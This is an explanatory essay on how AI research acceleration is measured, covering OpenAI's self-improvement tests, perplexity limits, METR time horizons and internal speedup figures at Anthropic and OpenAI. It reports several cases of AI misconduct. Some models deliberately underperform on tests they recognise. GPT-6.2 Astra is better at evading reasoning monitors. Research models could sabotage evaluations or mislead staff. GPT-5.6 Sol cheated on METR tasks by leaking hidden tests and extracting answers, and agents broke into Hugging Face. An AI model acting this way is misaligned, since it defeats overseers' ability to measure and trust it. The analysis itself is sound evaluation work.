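OpenAI faced a closer decision with the two models described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for self-improvement and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, below it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the five tests:

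- finding out why a failed OpenAI experiment went wrong, from its code and logs;
- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip;
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard;
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget;
- building models for machine-learning competitions.

These five tests are sensible measures of skill, and the first uses real research problems. However, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, and none of the tests involves a researcher. To measure that impact, OpenAI would have to compare how much its staff achieve with and without the model.

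The decision also depended heavily on which tests OpenAI chose. Astra and Sol scored very close together on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but differed substantially on several other tests. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests do not give a great picture but are good enough when combined with the staff's general experience of using the model. This is a fair assessment of a decision to declare a threshold crossed, since a company gains little by doing so wrongly. The same mixture of tests and impressions would be less reassuring if OpenAI used it to declare that a model was safely below Critical.

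Outside checks matter more for that decision, and they have been most limited for AI research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Part of the reason is that an outside group can write its own questions about viruses but cannot easily see how OpenAI's researchers spend their time.

Collman and colleagues make the more basic criticism that developers wrongly treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it shows only the least. A user may later find a better way to draw the ability out, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. The criticism of how developers treat results is no longer quite fair to OpenAI, which wrote in 2025 that it regards any single round of testing as a lower bound. The concern about deliberate underperformance has become more pressing. A model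 that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to score low if a high score triggers them, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than the previous Astra had.

The same system card suggests that the thresholds may measure the wrong thing. It describes how a research model could alter evaluation results, produce bad training data, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead staff about an experiment. These actions might look like ordinary work and affect the next generation of models, even if the laboratory were working no faster than it did in 2024.

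### A halt at a two-month time horizon

Some critics would replace OpenAI's Critical definition with one based on a model's time horizon. This is the working time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They propose halting development when the horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. They chose two months because a good researcher without AI takes about that long to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference.

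A halt at a two-month horizon would answer the complaint about undefined tests and take the decision away from the company. It would also come before AI reached the level of a superhuman research scientist. Its supporters admit that the two-month figure is also arbitrary, but the exact figure matters fairly little. If horizons double every three and a half months, a halt at one month or at four would come only three and a half months earlier or later.

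To measure how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. Having one person attempt each of 50 two-month tasks would take more than eight years of skilled labour, and one person per task is a poor sample. The proposal also does not address how capability would lead to harm. A model could write a publishable paper in half its attempts, and its developer might still understand everything it did.

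### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Pachocki's proposal avoids tasks altogether. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a short piece of text such as part of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

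A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

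He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. In its 30 November post, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is attractive because it does not saturate. Benchmarks from GPT-2's time are no longer useful for measuring current models, because every one of them would get nearly full marks, whereas a better model can always predict text a little better. Perplexity also works the same way whether people or AI did the research behind a model. A developer could measure it before anyone knew what the model could do, which is not possible with a test of a particular skill.

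The greatest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki concedes that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* uses OpenAI's own graph to show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same score. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would never have triggered a pause during the development of reasoning models. If automated researchers made their biggest advances in later stages of training, the limit would not detect those either.

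Comparisons between companies are also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot verify them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. Microsoft showed that a comparison is possible by running its MAI-2 base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission and the same way of dividing text. It reported 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which measures prediction per unit of stored text and does not depend on how a company defines a token.

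It's also unclear what a given improvement means. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, log-perplexity fell by 0.15. That drop removed a quarter of the reducible error if the floor is 0.3, and nearly half if it is 0.6. A rule that defined acceleration as a faster fall in perplexity could therefore miss an acceleration near the floor, where Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have warned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

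Perplexity would give companies a common number that is hard to saturate, which addresses part of the complaint about tests but not the complaint that the levels are arbitrary. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, and he extrapolated his range of 0.68 to 0.7 from a pattern that nobody had predicted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal leaves open what the monitoring milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

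The monitoring requirement may be the better half of the proposal, because it would directly test the step in the threat model that has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI already has some discouraging results on this. In some of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

### Measuring oversight, or slowing the cycle

The oversight records that Chan and colleagues want companies to keep come closest to addressing the complaint about conjecture. Companies could also use them to derive the thresholds, which currently lack a derivation. If a company found that its reviewers began to miss serious errors when research ran at 1.5 times the old pace, thresholds of two and five times would both be too high for that company.

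However, the records would come from the companies themselves, and those with the worst results would have the strongest reason to keep them private. The records also take time to accumulate, so a developer couldn't use them to set a threshold for a model due next month.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a rule that doesn't require measuring acceleration. Diario TI reports that he wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Public agencies or licensed outside testers could also block a model's training or release, which would address self-certification. With a 20-week generation as the 2024 baseline, a 60-day wait would limit the pace to about 2.3 times that of 2024, and a 90-day wait to about 1.6 times, even if everything else took no time.

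Safeguards of this kind are costly. Waiting leaves a very expensive model unused for research, and the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. Developers therefore have good reason to want a trigger that does not activate safeguards by mistake. Amodei's rule still needs a trigger, because somebody has to decide which models count as much more capable. Under that rule, a company that released many small improvements might never have to wait.

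## Task time horizons as evidence

Applying a rule like Amodei's requires some way to tell when one model is much more capable than the last, and a developer that wants its safeguards ready in time also needs a forecast. People most often use METR's time horizon for both. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes this in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* and argues that the chart cannot support such conclusions.

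### From timed tasks to a trend

A benchmark score, such as 70% on an exam, is weak evidence of what a model can do at work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed instead measuring models by how long humans take to do the tasks the models can complete.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If there are no successful attempts, a researcher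 estimates the length.

Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the logarithm of the human time, *t*. The formula simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

METR picks the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR then plots the logarithm of each model's *h* against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means horizons double at regular intervals.

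A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular one can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

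### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, set *p* to 0.8 in the formula and solve for *t*:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The curves for real models are flatter than that. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.81, which gives these chances of success:

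| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success rates decline slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring a somewhat higher success rate rules out most of the longer tasks. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

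The success rate used to define a time horizon matters when a developer decides what that horizon means for a threshold. A 50% success rate may be enough for an agent that can easily retry a failed step, but a researcher who can't easily check a result may need 98% before the work is worth delegating.

### The series so far

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) released the larger suite in January, it estimated the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, describes annual growth as rising from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold.

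| Model | Release | 50% horizon on the 1.1 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR calculated the first three figures before it corrected an error in March 2026, and the others afterward. GPT-5's horizon is more than an hour longer here than in METR's original report, although the model had not changed. Between the two estimates, METR added tasks, removed flawed ones and replaced the software that runs them.

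These estimates have wide confidence intervals. METR first reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger task suite narrowed the interval to 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but the upper limit is still almost four times the lower one.

The series then reached the limit of what the suite could measure. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert read the data file on 6 October and found no later entry. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded suite nearly saturated. Another forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, asked for tasks lasting between 16 hours and five days.

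METR published an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

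### Few long tasks and few human times

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models in 2025. A statistician who works with METR said in an online discussion that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and was surprised that critics didn't raise this more often.

METR found that 80% of the estimates that fill the gap fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours might take anywhere from two to 32 hours. The longest estimates are disproportionately likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

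Other errors make the figures too high or too low. Witkin argues that the people METR timed would have been faster under different incentives, which would make every horizon too long. METR accepts that top engineers at AI companies would be faster. But METR also ignores failed attempts, which makes horizons too short, because someone who gives up on a task after six hours needs more than six to complete it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took failures into account, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

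METR replies that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. Errors that affect only the longest tasks do change the doubling time, but only slightly over the whole series. The horizon grew from perhaps two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is about 14 doublings. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, it doubled about 13 times.

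This reply is much weaker for the recent acceleration. At one doubling every four months, a year contains only three doublings. The same error would remove one of them and lengthen the doubling time to six months, which is close to the old trend. Tom Cunningham raised this problem while working at METR, according to a list of limitations METR published in January 2026.

ErnestScribbler's results mostly support METR, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But he could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the completion times understate how hard the longest tasks are, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The seven-month trend since 2019 is therefore well supported, but the claim that growth has since almost doubled in speed depends heavily on tasks that few people have completed.

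### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most work lacks these features. A programmer, for example, usually has to find out what a colleague wanted, remember why somebody wrote the old code in a strange way, and decide whether the result is good enough.

METR agrees with this objection. In the original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and a follow-up study found that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone familiar with it might need far less time.

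Automatic marking also creates a subtler bias, because companies find it easiest to train models on tasks that can be marked automatically. Models may therefore improve faster on METR's suite than on work that can't be marked this way. METR acknowledges this problem in its list of limitations and says it is hard to avoid.

Measurements of real work inside companies suggest the gap is large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on such work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, so their performance on real work is improving.

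METR's most direct response is the November update, which added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed, Newsroom America reports.

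This objection is correct about the level of the horizon, and METR has never claimed otherwise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR blog post that introduced the chart, says that the models of the time couldn't reliably handle even the work of a remote assistant. The trend is harder to judge. If the gap between clean and messy tasks is constant, progress on messy tasks is only delayed. With a tenfold gap and a doubling time of four months, the horizon on messy tasks would reach the current horizon on clean tasks in about 13 months. If the gap keeps growing, the chart overstates progress on the work that an AI research threshold covers. METR's data series on tasks requiring judgement is too short to show which is happening.

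### Software and other fields

Critics also object that the chart covers little besides software. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In January 2026, METR listed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world as about two minutes.

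Witkin replied to a reader of Transformer that these other trends do not confirm the first one. Many of their estimates of how long the tasks take people are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and companies train heavily on all of these benchmarks. Trends with the same flaws can match and still all be wrong. This is a good reason to treat the trends in other fields as weaker evidence than they seem, though shared flaws would have to grow steadily over time to produce an exponential trend alone.

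The narrow range of tasks in METR's suite matters more for autonomy thresholds than for AI research thresholds. AI research consists largely of programming and machine learning, so the suite covers much of what an AI research threshold concerns. To replicate, however, a model has to pass identity checks, earn money and avoid detection by defenders, and a software horizon of 12 hours gives little indication of whether it could do any of these.

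### How much the statistics matter

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such penalties to keep a curve from following random variation too closely, but this one was a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. This shortened the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

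The curve remains sensitive to surprising failures. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

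METR also tested other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6, which was affected more than other models because it was so near the end of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

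Most of the alternatives lower the estimate, which is a reason to doubt the headline figure. But the largest reduction cuts the estimate by only slightly more than half, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent pace. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions.

The 80% horizons are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, claimed that METR overstates them by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones pull average success down. Researchers connected with METR replied that their curve already reflects this variation. One of them had built a similar model and found 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The reanalysis's author conceded having misdescribed METR's method but maintained that the data were too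 limited to settle the question. Competent statisticians have used the same data to get estimates that differ by a factor of 20, so developers shouldn't base a threshold on 80% horizons.

Another problem is the unit of measurement, human time. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Human time is meant to solve this, but does so only if a doubling means roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 26 AI systems and found that it doesn't. Tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,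 though both are tenfold increases.

Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024 may therefore have been easier than it looked. The finding explains little of the growth since then, because above 30 minutes Fithian's curve is close to the straight line METR assumes.

### Which growth curve

An exponential trend is only one of several that fit. The LessWrong reanalysis fitted four kinds of growth to the 1.1 data and found that they explained the past equally well. Their forecasts are very different:

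| Kind of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The reanalysis includes the seemingly absurd 125-year figure as a level at which forecasters might expect AI to automate coding completely. The dates are averages, each with a range of a year or more around it.

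METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It sees no sign of growth levelling off. A METR researcher added that the longer series, which goes back to GPT-2, supports exponential or slightly faster growth. METR also accepts an argument that growth will eventually accelerate, because an AI able to do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, which regular doublings never reach.

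The reanalysis is right about forecasts. METR notes in its own list that changing one assumption about how growth accelerates in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on that assumption. A developer can use the chart to plan for the next year or so, when all the curves except the one that levels off give similar forecasts, but not to tell whether to expect explosive growth or a plateau.

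Forecasters have also erred in both directions. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post argued that the model's 25-minute horizon at 80% success was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose accelerating curve required four hours by the end of the year. No model met that deadline, but by Naam's reading of the chart, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months late. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee writes that, of the forecasts she made in mid-January for all of 2026, those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later.

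### Public tasks

*How to game the METR plot* warns that a company could raise its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by training on the right topics, because METR publishes the topic of every task. Only 14 tasks fall in the critical range, so a little extra training on their topics could raise the horizon considerably.

METR keeps most of the 228 tasks private. Full descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of them, with a request not to train on them. When METR recalculated the horizons without these 34, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, and some of them rose, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of this difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On one of these, which involves training a chatbot, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one.

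Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at tasks like these, which involve making a program run better or faster. METR therefore thinks the high scores are genuine, but five tasks accounted for almost five hours of the model's horizon.

Leaving out the public tasks shows whether a model has seen the answers, but it does not rule out training on similar problems, because the topics of the private tasks are also public. Such training isn't cheating if the skill carries over to ordinary work, and a company that wants to automate AI research has good reason to do it. Such training widens the gap between performance on the suite and performance on other tasks, so this concern is a version of the objection about clean tasks.

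### Cheating

In June 2026, METR could not get a stable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The result was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026).

METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model's estimated time horizon is lower if METR scores these attempts as failures than if it accepts the answers.

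The two results differ by a factor of 24, which is between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. None of the statistical choices changes the estimate by nearly as much. To guard against cheating, METR has software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. METR also openly declined to treat the June figures as robust. But the review process catches only what reviewers notice, and more capable models will probably cheat in ways that are harder to see.

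Neither way of scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats skill at breaking tests as skill at software engineering. For a developer worried about autonomy, the cheating may be more informative than the time horizon, since METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later did so mainly to find out how their test was scored.

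This is the strongest objection to using the time horizon to measure the newest models, but it applies much less to the trend up to early 2026, when METR detected less cheating.

### What a developer can infer from a horizon

Witkin told readers that the right amount to change their minds because of the chart is "zero". He accepts that AI is getting better at software engineering but thinks the noise hides how much and how fast. His conclusion goes too far, because errors of a factor of two or three, though serious when comparing two models released in the same month, can't account for a rise from a few seconds to many hours. Several independent reanalyses have also produced doubling times close to METR's, including 4.3 months in the LessWrong post.

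The chart therefore supports the conclusion that AI has improved enormously at well-specified software and research tasks, and that it did so at a fairly regular rate until early 2026. For years, a short horizon, like a poor score on RE-Bench, was also good evidence that a model was far below any AI research threshold, but that evidence is no longer available for the leading models.

The chart doesn't give a date for automated research. According to METR's list, estimating a speed-up from a horizon requires data on how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and redoing what it got wrong. Suppose a researcher has ten four-hour tasks and uses a model with a four-hour horizon, which succeeds at half of them. If instructing the model and checking its work takes an hour per task, the researcher spends ten hours on that and 20 redoing the failed tasks, for a total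 of 30 hours instead of 40. If it takes two hours per task, the total is 40 hours and the same model saves no time.

A task time horizon is even weaker evidence of harm, because it measures what a model can do when asked and gives no information about whether people could oversee a laboratory full of such models.

None of the AI research thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Amazon uses a time horizon as its trigger, and the halt at two months is only a proposal from critics. METR is also cautious about connecting time horizons to these thresholds. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, using five tasks chosen to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

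A horizon could still help a developer decide when to start preparing. If a company needs a year to build its safeguards and horizons double every four months, horizons will grow eightfold before the safeguards are ready. A company that wanted them in place at a two-month horizon would have to start when horizons reached about one working week. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it could wait until about two and a half weeks. Both starting points are well beyond 16 hours, so between May and November 2026, METR's public chart could not have shown reliably whether a model had reached either.

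## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

METR's public chart no longer tracked the leading models in 2026, but the companies that build those models can observe how much they help their own researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this that year, and in November METR published an outside study of Anthropic. These figures bear more directly on AI research thresholds than any benchmark score does, because the danger those thresholds address begins with faster research.

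### Code, tasks and research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Merged code is code the company has accepted into its working software, so the figure excludes discarded drafts. However, it does not measure speed. If AI writes 80% of the code, total output could be five times the old level, if people write as much as they used to, or unchanged, if they write only a fifth as much.

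Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, according to a METR researcher's analysis of the figure (Kwa, 2026).

In September, Anthropic added an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

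Even taken at face value, the 26% figure implies only a modest speedup. If the index measures shares of the staff's former working time, and Claude's share now takes them no time, the staff would need 74% of the time they used to, which would make the laboratory about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from Claude's help with work that people lead.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data by Benjamin Todd, who founded the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The two values for February and August can't support a date by themselves, because the date depends on the curve drawn through them. A straight line reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it a year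 later, while a standard S-shaped curve reaches half within about two months of August.

OpenAI records how often its agents succeed at real research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. By its own figures, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These data are more useful than the share of merged code that AI wrote because they include the failures.

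### From more code to more research

Eight times as much code would produce less than eight times as much research, because researchers do more than write code. In one standard economic model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power equal to coding's share of the work, if everything else stays the same. If coding is a third of the work, eight times as much code doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Output rises 2.8-fold if coding is half the work and 1.5-fold if it is a fifth.

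In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and a coding share of one third then multiplies output by only 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His estimate is also for a single researcher, and a laboratory gains less than its researchers do if their experiments have to wait for chips.

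A controlled trial could avoid most of these assumptions by randomly choosing the tasks on which developers may use AI. METR has run such trials, but AI has become so useful that their results are now unreliable. In February, METR (2026) quoted a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20, because they might have to do them without AI. When developers withhold such tasks, the trial understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out the cases in which AI saves the most time.

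Staff surveys are easy to run, and Anthropic has relied on them in its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claims about automated research and recommended that the survey use a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in that report. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had since learned about Claude Opus 4.6, including from METR's own tests.

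### How far researchers can rely on agents

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, uses the companies' task data to argue that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. Naam found 80% horizons for such work of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He compared these with the horizons the benchmark trend would predict for the same models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions were too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

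Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI first published monthly results for January to July and extended the series in November. By his reading, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

The size of the gap is the better-supported half of the argument. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Part of the gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and he cites an estimate that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google, or about two doublings.

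The claim about growth relies on a few months of data from one company, because Google published results for only one period. Researchers also tend to give better agents harder tasks. An hour-long task that an OpenAI researcher gave an agent in October may have been harder than one from June. If so, the horizon would seem to grow slowly even though the agents were improving quickly.

An agent with a 16-minute horizon can still speed up research substantially. A researcher who starts ten attempts at once and can easily recognise the good one gains a lot, even if the agent usually fails. Naam's data are strong evidence that AI could not yet run OpenAI's research, but they don't rule out a large speed-up in research run by people.

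### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure the pace of AI progress. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work.

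The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

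Drawing also on the interviews and the private data, METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the study shared this view.

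METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

People at Anthropic still direct the research and use Claude mostly as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. This fits Naam's data, because agents that succeed reliably only on short tasks can be excellent assistants to researchers but poor replacements for them. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would matter more soon.

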